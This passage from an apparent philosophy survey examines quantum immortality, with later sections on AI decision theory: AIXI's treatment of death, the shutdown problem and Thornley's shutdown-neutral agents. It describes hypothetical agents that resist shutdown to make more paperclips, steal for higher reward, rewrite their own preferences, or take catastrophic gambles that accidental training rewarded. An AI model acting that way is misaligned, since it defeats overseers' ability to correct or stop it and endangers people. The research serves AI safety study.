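*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* imagines a civilisation that gambles by accident. Twenty years from now, engineers invent a cheap, clean kind of fusion reactor, and within another twenty years it supplies almost all the world's energy. Physicists then find a theory that unites quantum mechanics with gravity and passes every test. Some of them work out that, according to the theory, the reactors are creating bubbles of true vacuum so fast that everyone should expect to die within five minutes, even though the reactors have already been running for more than twenty years.

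After a long debate, the scientists agree that many worlds is true, that the reactors constantly destroy the world, and that the only people still alive are in the branches that escaped. The mortalists are terrified at first and want the reactors closed, but immediate closure would cause economic collapse, famine and war, and most of the public doesn't believe the scientists. Others propose a slow phase-out, which makes little sense if each hour brings almost certain destruction. Nobody acts, and as the years pass in what looks like a stable utopia, the terror fades, more people become immortalists, and concerned mortalists come to seem like fanatics.

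This story is designed to avoid distractions in Tegmark's version. The danger comes from a useful technology, no one is left to grieve, and people die at the moment of branching. Survival is so unlikely that luck is no longer a tempting explanation for it. People also can't decline another round, because the danger is continuous and hard to stop.

The paper says that if Carroll is right to dread sudden oblivion, people in this world ought to remain terrified, and it calls that implausible. It concludes that immortalism better describes what people care about, once they have recovered from the shock and have nobody else to worry about.

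### What survival could teach them

The story depends on the survivors first accepting their survival as evidence for many worlds. Papineau would object that each of them has learned "I am the survivor", not just "there is a survivor". *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* compares this objection with an argument by the philosopher Roger White about the constants of physics. Almost any significant change to those constants would apparently have made life impossible. Some philosophers explain why the constants permit life by supposing that there are many universes with different constants, so that some were bound to permit it. White replied in 2000 that many universes would explain why *some* universe permits life, but wouldn't make it any more likely that *this* one would.

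According to both arguments, an opponent replaces a specific piece of evidence with a vaguer one. The paper concludes that either both arguments succeed or both fail, and notes that philosophers still disagree about White's. This conclusion is uncomfortable for the mortalists the paper discusses, because Carroll, Papineau and Wallace have all shown some sympathy for explaining the constants by the existence of many universes.

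A mortalist might distinguish the cases because the person in a quantum suicide experiment exists beforehand, whereas nobody existed before the universe had its constants. She can take her existence for granted and ask how likely she was to survive, which gives the same small number with one world or many. The paper answers that defenders of White have taken the existence of this universe for granted in the same way, and that this reasoning again requires a fact about which survivor is really her. The comparison is a problem for anyone who accepts one argument and rejects the other. But it doesn't show that survival confirms many worlds, since a mortalist can accept White's conclusion too.

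Szegedy offers an opposing calculation, based on a harmless experiment. A trusted committee announces a 20-digit binary number and then flips a quantum coin 20 times. If the flips match the number, people in that branch learn that "someone got extremely lucky". A match was certain to occur in some branch if many worlds is true, but had only about a one in a million chance if there is a single world. By this calculation, people who started at even odds between the two should become almost certain of many worlds.

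However, people in every branch could claim the same proof, including those whose flips didn't match. Whatever sequence they saw, somebody was certain to see it if there are many worlds, and it had one chance in a million if there is only one. One commenter on *Quantum Russian Roulette* objects that the chance of seeing the announced number was the same on both views. The immortalist has a better case when the losers die, because then nobody is left to see another result.

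Mallah's argument from the share of observers who survive is also weaker when the gamble could destroy a whole civilisation. Turchin replies that this share is the same with one world or many only if there are enough players. If 200 people each play 20 rounds, a single world has only one chance in several thousand of containing any survivor, so finding one would surprise even an outsider. A civilisation with one shared trigger is in effect a single player, much like the lone observer for whom Mallah made an exception. Aliens beyond the device's reach would be as hard to persuade of many worlds as Tegmark's bystanders.

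A third possibility in the reactor story is that the theory is wrong and the reactors are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the people in the story begin with a credence of 0.001 in harmless reactors and divide the rest equally between dangerous reactors in one world and dangerous reactors in many. Twenty years of survival practically rules out dangerous reactors in one world. The other two possibilities guarantee a survivor, so on the immortalist's reckoning the credence in dangerous reactors and many worlds rises to about 0.998.

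Someone who treats weight as probability reaches the opposite conclusion. If the chance of a fatal bubble is one half every five minutes, the surviving weight after twenty years is 1 divided by a number with more than 633,000 digits. An error in even the best-tested theory would be more likely than survival at those odds, so this person should conclude that the reactors are harmless and not fear them. The terrified mortalists in the story must therefore reason like immortalists about the past and like Carroll about the future, since following Papineau on both would leave them unafraid.

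### Whether comfort is evidence

The paper treats the survivors' calm as a form of revealed preference, economists' term for what people's behaviour shows they want. It acknowledges that the calm may come partly from normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will go on as they always have, but says the story still tests which attitude people can live with.

To check this, suppose only one world exists, the reactors are just as dangerous, and the inhabitants have been extremely lucky for twenty years. They would have the same memories and the same peaceful streets, and their fear would fade in the same way, but nobody would conclude that running the reactors had been reasonable. Since the calm would appear with or without many worlds, it can't be evidence that many worlds made the risk acceptable.

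People's behaviour in the story also doesn't reveal much about what they want. They keep the reactors on, but most of them don't believe in the danger, and closing the reactors threatens famine. To find out whether they were indifferent to the destroyed branches, we would have to offer them an equally good source of energy without the bubbles. If they gave up even a little to switch, that would show that those branches mattered to them.

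Fear is also a poor measure of what someone thinks about a choice. People who live near a volcano may stop worrying and still think that building there was a mistake. Carroll's position requires him to count the branches in which he dies, but he doesn't have to stay afraid for decades. A mortalist who feels calm could still want the reactors closed, for the same reason as one who is afraid.

People may find immortalism easier to live with after twenty years in that world. If there is no fact about which attitude is correct, that could be a good reason for them to adopt it. But it would give an earlier generation no reason to switch the reactors on, because that generation could still choose a future in which the branches with living people carried nearly all the weight.

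### How many people, and how well they live

So far, one number has stood for the worth of a world. Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, separates that worth into how many people there are and how well each one lives. Suppose the present world contains 10 billion people at welfare level 1. The prize, worth five times as much, could be the same 10 billion people at level 5, or 50 billion people at level 1.

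The total view adds up everyone's welfare. If we multiply the welfare in each branch by the branch's weight, either version of the prize gives 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. This is less than 1, so a follower of this view declines. Each destroyed branch counts as a loss because it could have contained billions of lives worth living. Mallah's proposal to add up measure times quality of life is a view of this kind.

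Adding up people without weights is a form of branch counting and has no definite answer. So although Price would question multiplying by branch weights, someone who holds the total view on many worlds has good reason to do it, whether or not they think people on low-weight branches are worth less.

The average view looks at welfare per person. If it covers only people who are alive after the gamble, the destroyed branches drop out, as they do under the survivor-only rule. The average is then

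(sum of w × n × a) / (sum of w × n)

where w is a branch's weight, n is its population and a is their average welfare. This is Albert's fatness rule with population in place of body mass. It gives the gamble a value of 5 if the winners are better off, but only 1 if there are simply more of them. So a follower of the average view accepts the first version of the prize and is indifferent to the second, while the survivor-only agent accepts both.

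A commenter on *Quantum Russian Roulette* calls the game a good *reductio ad absurdum* of average utilitarianism, since on the total view being alive with no money can be better than being dead. Another commenter observes that the average view implies we should kill everyone below the average, repeatedly, until one person is left. Others reply that people living under such a policy would be miserable, so it wouldn't raise the average among beings like us. That reply is weaker when everyone in a branch dies at once and without warning.

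The average view can avoid the conclusion by counting whole lives, including those of people who die. Suppose everyone now alive has had 40 years at level 1 and can expect another 40. If the civilisation declines, each life contains 80 units of welfare. If it accepts and the winners spend their remaining 40 years at level 5, lives contain 40 units on the losing branches and 240 on the winning one. The weighted average is

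0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 240 = 60

and a follower of this version declines. If the prize is 40 billion extra people who each live 80 years at level 1, the average is about 54, and the answer is the same.

On some views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Most people who hold such a view think that death harms people by taking away the rest of their lives. They don't count the absence of future generations as a loss, but they still decline the gamble, because 10 billion people would lose a level of 1 in branches with a total weight of 0.9 and gain at most 4 in branches with a total weight of 0.1.

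Someone who combines this kind of view with the Epicurean claim that death isn't bad for the dead will think that painless extinction harms nobody, and so will be indifferent to it. They will accept the gamble if the prize benefits people who already exist. If the prize only creates new people, they have no reason to prefer either choice.

| View | Same people, five times better off | Five times as many people |
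|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, weighted | Declines | Declines |
| Average among those alive afterwards | Accepts | Indifferent |
| Average over whole lives | Declines | Declines |
| Harms and benefits to present people, death a harm | Declines | Declines |
| Harms and benefits to present people, painless death no harm | Accepts | Indifferent |

The gamble can be acceptable on two views, the Epicurean and the average, and on both it would be acceptable at almost any survival weight. On the Epicurean view it would also be acceptable in a single world, but the average view requires a survivor to average over, which only many worlds guarantees. Neither view settles whether the gamblers may act without consent. Someone can think that painless extinction harms nobody and still think it wrong to override people who have asked to live.

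### The bystander's 90 per cent

Suppose one person in the civilisation follows the Born rule and learns that the others are about to take the example gamble. She can accept many worlds and still see a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Milan Ćirković argued in *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?* (2004) that even if a theory without collapse is correct, people can coherently match their expectations to the objective chances. He attributes the apparent exception in quantum suicide to the use of terms that are badly defined in the quantum context.

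A page hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, quotes the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre as warning that it would be "foolish (and selfish) in the extreme" to let the possibility of quantum immortality guide any life-and-death choice. The charge of selfishness fits a player who leaves a family behind, but people who gamble with a whole civilisation may sincerely believe they are doing everyone a favour. The bystander has to treat them as she would treat well-meaning people about to start a machine that will probably kill everybody.

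Some bystanders may live far away. The bubbles in the reactor story would eventually destroy everything they could reach at the speed of light, including any civilisations that had never heard of the reactors. A distant colony that the gamble couldn't reach would survive to mourn the people at home, so the objection from bereavement would apply again.

The two sides would struggle to reach a bargain. The bystander would give up as much as half the value of the present world to stop the gamble, since she prefers anything above 0.5 to taking it. A survivor-only gambler would give up almost four-fifths of the prize to go ahead, since they prefer any prize above 1 to staying put. But offering the bystander a share of the winnings wouldn't help, because even the whole prize is too small to persuade her.

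## Whether a machine could come to reason this way

A human gambler would have to accept an argument before ignoring the branches in which they die. An artificial agent with no beliefs about quantum mechanics might gamble the same way because of how its designers defined its goal or averaged its results.

### What the agent's goal counts

Suppose engineers build an agent to maximise the number of flourishing people. A destroyed branch contains none, so the agent values the example gamble at 0.5 and declines. If it later becomes convinced of many worlds, it will expect both outcomes to occur, but the destroyed branch will still contain nobody, so it will still decline. The same is true of an agent that values paperclips, or any other quantity that doesn't depend on the agent being there to see it. Belief in many worlds would change such an agent's choices only if it valued the set of branches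 as a whole, for instance by applying diminishing returns to their total.

An agent that values only its own future reward will still decline the gamble if it scores a destroyed branch at 0. To follow the survivor-only rule, it must also rescale the weights of the surviving branches, so a selfish goal is not enough to produce the rule.

Training could introduce the rescaling by accident. Suppose developers run 100 simulations of the gamble, and any run that ends in destruction crashes before it saves a score. Ninety runs crash and ten save a score of 5. If the developers average only the saved scores, the gamble will seem to be worth 5, and they will train the agent to accept it. The agent would then accept such gambles whether there was one world or many.

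A weight-insensitive rule could come from a planning program that searches for any sequence of events ending in success and ignores how likely each event is. This search works if the agent controls every step, but if chance decides some of them, the program behaves like Finkelstein's Optimist.

In the surviving branches, experience would not correct these mistakes. *Quantum Suicide in Many-Worlds Implies P=NP* (2026) applies quantum suicide, much as Almond did, to problems whose answers are quick to check but seem slow to find. The survivors see the first guess succeed every time and conclude that such problems are easy. A machine that learned only from their records would reach the same conclusion.

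### Death as missing probability

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, initially treats simpler ones as more likely, updates on what it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could carry out the full calculation.

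The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Some programs stop producing output, and no general method can tell in advance which ones will, so the mathematics has to allow for hypotheses that run out. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying:

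probability of death = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts)

AIXI chooses each action in response to a history that ends in a percept. If no percept arrives, AIXI can't act again, and it seems natural to call that death.

Suppose the agent in the example gamble receives a reward of 1 at every step in the present world and would receive 5 at every step in the better one. If it accepts, it will receive a percept from the better world with probability 0.1. The remaining 0.9 is assigned to no percept and adds nothing to the expected reward, so the gamble is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The agent declines because this is less than 1. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent maximising this value behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step, without anyone having to program that 0 into it.

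The hidden 0 has an odd consequence. Suppose the designers subtract 6 from every reward:

keep the present world: 1 − 6 = −5

take the gamble: 0.1 × (5 − 6) = −0.1

The agent now accepts the gamble, and it would prefer certain death to the gamble because death is worth 0. Its choice changes because the subtraction lowers the value of every outcome except death. Subtracting the same amount from all outcomes, including death, should not change anyone's choices. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for a version of the agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some action has a value above 0, the agent avoids certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes any action that makes death certain.

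They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself until it became superintelligent. They admit that such an agent would pose its own dangers and that a safe method of self-destruction would be hard to design. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) adds that the agent would not be very useful, since it would shut itself down instead of working. If the example gamble were its only way to die, it would destroy its civilisation along with itself.

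### Rescaling the missing probability

Solomonoff normalisation takes probabilities that sum to less than 1 and divides each by their sum, so that they sum to 1. In the example, 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, and the gamble is worth 1 × 5 = 5, as it is under the survivor-only rule. Subtracting 6 from every reward no longer changes which option is better, because the gamble falls to −1 and the present world to −5, leaving the gamble ahead by 4. If death is certain, the division becomes 0/0, and the agent again cannot assign a value to it.

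Martin and colleagues don't recommend choosing this way. They use the rescaling to define a safe version of each risky environment. In the safe version, the agent can't die, but everything else keeps the same relative probabilities.

Solomonoff normalisation rescales at each step, which makes a difference when a choice has several steps. The survivor-only agent came into conflict with its later selves when a coin led to a world worth 1 in branch A, or to a choice in branch B between a safe world worth 4 and a gamble for 5. Suppose a machine receives a percept between the toss and the gamble. Nobody has died at the toss, so it has nothing to rescale until the gamble. Before the toss, it therefore values the plan to gamble in B at

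0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3

and the plan to play safe at 2.5. It wants to gamble both before and after the toss, so the conflict disappears. But if no percept arrives between the toss and the gamble, the machine rescales once over both, and the plan to gamble is worth only about 1.36. A machine could thus follow a version of the rule that is consistent over time, but the value it gave to a plan would depend on how often its sensors reported.

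### What AIXI comes to believe about its survival

AIXI does not rescale, but it assigns some probability to the safe twin of any risky environment, and that probability grows as it survives. Suppose it starts out thinking that an environment that kills it with probability 1/2 at each step and that environment's safe twin are equally likely. After it survives ten steps, the probability it assigns to the dangerous environment has fallen to 1 in 1,025. Only dying would be evidence for the dangerous environment, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero whatever the true danger.

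AIXI becomes sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them. If it never jumps off a cliff, it gets no evidence about jumping and may go on believing that a jump would be fatal.

This means ordinary learning can lead an agent to take the gamble even if it counts death in full. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent confident that the device in the example gamble kills with probability 0.9, and assigns the remaining 0.1 per cent to its being harmless. It values the gamble at about 0.5 and declines. Somebody then exposes it to the device three times, with no prize, and it survives each time. The two hypotheses are now about equally likely, so it values the gamble at about 2.75 and accepts. Unlike an immortalist, who accepts while still believing in the danger, this agent accepts because it now doubts that the device is dangerous.

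The missing probability in the work of Martin and colleagues could be ordinary chance in a single world, so their work does not rest on many worlds. They also warn that AIXI can't be computed and that the agents people build may behave differently. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing probability has to mean death. A hypothesis that stops making predictions might just leave open what happens next, and they argue that treating the missing probability as total ignorance is equally natural. They calculate expected utilities with Choquet integrals, a tool for imprecise probabilities, and recover AIXI's standard value as a special case. On their reading, an agent that rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one would be ignoring the limits of its knowledge rather than its own death.

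### Preferences between futures of equal length

Some researchers, for reasons unrelated to physics, want to build agents that ignore the chance of their own shutdown. An agent can usually achieve more of its goal by staying switched on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out an earlier theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that have transitive preferences and meet a few other conditions. The theorem shows that such an agent will want to stop people from pressing the off button if it thinks it can do more good while running.

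*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, where length means the time until shutdown. Such an agent can prefer five paperclips to four if both futures end at the same time, but has no preference between a shorter future and a longer one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent calculates an option's expected utility separately for each possible length and adds up the results, without weighting them by how likely each length is.

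In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip and has a 10 per cent chance of making 2 more. If it resists, it doesn't make the first paperclip but has a 90 per cent chance of making the other 2. Resisting has the higher expected total, 1.8 against 1.2. The neutral agent instead adds the totals for the shorter and longer runs, without weighting them by probability. It gets 1 + 3 = 4 for allowing shutdown and 0 + 2 = 2 for resisting, so it allows shutdown.

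If we treat shutdown as death, a survivor-only agent would also allow it, because in the futures where it keeps running, it has 3 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 2 if it resists. The neutral agent and the survivor-only agent both ignore how an option changes their probability of being shut down. Thornley does not make the comparison with quantum suicide, and the proposal works the same way in a single world.

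Thornley accepts that neutral agents can be reckless. Suppose one is making money for its user. Honest work earns $1 and carries a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, while theft earns $2 and carries a 99 per cent chance. Either way, the agent will earn another $100 if it keeps running. The user should expect $100 from work and $3 from theft. But the neutral agent adds its total earnings if shut down early to its total if it keeps running, without weighting either by its probability. It gets 1 + 101 = 102 for work and 2 + 102 = 104 for theft, so it steals. A survivor-only agent would also steal, because an agent that keeps running ends up with $102 from theft and $101 from work.

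Unlike the survivor-only agent, the neutral agent still gives weight to what happens in futures that end early. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so being destroyed in any other way counts as a loss. Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot can either cross a busy road, with an even chance of being destroyed, or wait and lose one step's work. The shutdown signal will come at the same time in either case. Crossing is worth 4 if the robot survives and 0 if it doesn't, an average of 2, while waiting is worth 3, so the neutral robot waits. A survivor-only robot would ignore the outcome in which it is destroyed, value crossing at 4, and cross.

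The example gamble also destroys the agent without sending it a signal. Thornley counts never receiving the signal as one of the possible lengths, so winning and losing lead to futures of equal length. The neutral agent values the gamble at 0.5 and declines.

| Choice | Ordinary expected utility | Neutral agent | Survivor-only agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow or resist shutdown | Resists | Allows | Allows |
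| Work or steal | Works | Steals | Steals |
| Wait or cross a busy road | Waits | Waits | Crosses |
| Example gamble, no shutdown signal | Declines | Declines | Accepts |

The neutral agent's caution about the gamble depends on that definition of shutdown. Suppose the agent's designers counted destruction as shutdown, and early shutdown was worth 0 and possible whatever the agent did. The gamble would then score 0 + 5 and the present world 0 + 1, so the agent would accept the gamble no matter how little weight the winning branch had.

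Thornley compares the proposal with designs by Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman, which are closer to the survivor-only rule because their agents behave as if they were certain that shutdown would never happen. Thornley objects that such agents have no reason to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command, and that they will make long-term investments even when shutdown is almost certain to come first. A neutral agent lacks a preference about shutdown but can still know exactly how likely it is. Thornley thinks this is safer than teaching an agent that shutdown is impossible, since an agent taught this might discover the truth or revise its other beliefs to fit the false one.

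Thornley's answer to recklessness is that people can shut the agent down and retrain it, for example to count theft as a loss. The agent won't resist, so they can try as many times as they need. That is a good answer if the agent steals something, but it doesn't help if the agent loses an existential gamble, because nobody would be left to retrain it.

### Whether the agent would edit its own values

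An agent whose preferences conflict over time has some reason to change them. Thornley discusses a related problem called managing the news. A neutral agent has earned $2 when a coin toss decides whether it can earn more. On one result it will earn nothing more, and on the other it could earn another $3 but will probably be shut down early first. Before the toss, the agent gains by building a robot that will prevent early shutdown if the second result comes up. Its average earnings in the longer futures then rise from $2.50 to about $3.33, because more of those futures include the extra $3. The survivor-only agent similarly raised its average by destroying its disappointing branches. After the toss, the neutral agent would not pay anything to resist shutdown.

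Preferences like these may expose an agent to money pumps, which are series of trades that each seem attractive but together leave it worse off. Thornley thinks there is only a limited risk that this threat would lead neutral agents to rewrite their preferences. Rewriting them is likely to be difficult and resource-intensive, and people can make it more so. A neutral agent would also choose the method that needs the fewest resources, and people would probably notice in time to shut the agent down.

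A survivor-only agent would judge any change to its values by the values it already has. If it adopted the Born rule, it would decline the example gamble and keep a world worth 1 when it could have expected 5, so it has a strong reason not to change. In the coin example, adopting the Born rule before the toss would stop the agent from gambling in B, but it could get the same benefit by binding itself and leaving its other values alone. Conflict over time therefore gives it no reason to start caring about the branches it destroys. If it rescales one step at a time, it may not face any conflict.

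Outside pressure may not remove such values either. A commenter on Miller and Turchin's post observes that an agent indifferent to being killed in its sleep would accept every bet that offered a tiny gain, and would soon vanish from nearly all worlds, so everyone else should expect almost never to meet one. Developers who survive these failures can build something else, but if each failure kills them too, nobody corrects the design. Ordinary tests might also miss the problem, because a survivor-only agent chooses exactly as a Born-weighted agent does whenever every outcome leaves it alive.

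### Expecting both catastrophe and survival

AI could also be the danger that a believer in quantum immortality expects to survive. Turchin and Miller (2025) ask what such believers should expect to save them if they also think humanity would need extreme luck to survive AI. Turchin and Miller argue that anyone who holds both beliefs has to reject simple Bayesian reasoning or go beyond it.

Their earlier forum post reuses the figures from the case of the sleeper who guesses a digit of π. The digit corresponds to the fixed fact of whether AI is an existential danger, with a credence of 0.1 that it is not. The seven coins correspond to the luck humanity will need if AI is dangerous, which has a weight of 1/128. A survivor who updates in the ordinary way will again be about 93 per cent confident that AI was never such a danger. But people who are certain of surviving already know that they will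 reach this conclusion. If they adopt it now, their confidence jumps from 10 to 93 per cent, although they have learned nothing about AI.

Miller and Turchin see three possible responses. People can give up estimating the cause of their survival. They can accept the 93 per cent now, although the same reasoning would let them predict an unknown digit of π by staking their lives on it. Or they can suppose that events which will help them survive are already visible, an idea Miller and Turchin call "future anthropic shadow". One suggested example is a higher risk of war around Taiwan, which could cut the supply of computer chips and slow AI development. Turchin concedes that they have not proved this.

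The post also considers the reasoning that left the sleeper with a 1 in 10 chance of having guessed right. Applied to AI, it implies that believers should be 90 per cent confident that luck will be what saves them. This could affect how they invest, because shares in AI companies may do very well if humanity survives powerful AI by luck, but may not if it survives because AI disappoints.

Someone who follows the Born rule doesn't face this puzzle, because they aren't certain beforehand that they will survive and would learn something from surviving. An immortalist who adopts the 93 per cent now may also stop worrying about AI, although the original figures still imply a 0.9 × 127/128, or about 89 per cent, chance of extinction.

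### Evidence from present AI systems

There appears to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 of how language models answer questions about quantum suicide or many-worlds gambles, though one could easily have been missed. The nearest evidence, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), concerns ordinary risks. It found that language models' choices fit prospect theory, which describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point. The effect of wording varied between scenarios. If these findings carry over to many-worlds gambles, a model's answer to the example gamble may depend on whether the question describes a weight of 0.9 as lost or a weight of 0.1 as saved.

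*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested five leading models on uncertainty, risk and set-shifting (adapting when the rules of a task change), with favourable results. But a model that handles ordinary risks well could still follow the survivor-only rule. A model's answers about a hypothetical gamble are also weak evidence of how an agent built on it would act.

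There is some evidence that training can make agents indifferent to shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train agents with a special reward function to pursue goals while choosing at random between futures of different lengths. Thornley reports that the method works in simple settings, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* extends the work to other learning agents and to language models. This training is deliberate and concerns a shutdown signal, so it does not show that a system would accidentally come to ignore its own destruction.

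Researchers could test a system for survivor-only values by offering it the same gamble in several forms. If it declined when the losers would live on in misery worth 0 but accepted when they would die, it would be leaving the dead out of its evaluation. If it accepted when a quantum event decided the result but declined when a digit of π did, belief in many worlds would probably be affecting its choice as well.
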